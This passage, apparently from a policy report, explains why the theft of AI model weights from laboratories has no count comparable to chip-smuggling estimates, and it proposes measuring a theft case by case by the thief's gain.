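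### Why theft from laboratories has no comparable figure

Investigators can count missing chips by subtracting the number they find from the number a company bought, as Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's servers showed. This does not work for a model or a research method, because the owner still has the original after a thief copies it. RAND's scores cannot substitute for a count because they do not measure how often thefts happen.

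One could try to measure a stolen model by the number of chips a rival would have needed to train it. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would have needed about 3,200 H100s running for a year at full theoretical speed. That is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, so by this measure the theft would rank near the bottom.

The conversion leaves out most of what the thief gains, because the final training run comes after years of research, failed experiments and work on data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report that the final run for its V3 model used $5.6 million worth of computing, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware serves many projects, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show how little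 of a developer's investment the final run may represent.

The value of a theft also depends on the thief. The same weights might save a large Chinese developer some months, give a criminal group an ability it could never have built, or be almost useless to someone without chips. No single number covers all three cases, but an analyst can still compare laboratory theft with smuggling by describing a specific theft and thief, then estimating how many smuggled chips would do the same damage. That estimate would be a judgement, and its range should be at least as wide as those for smuggling.
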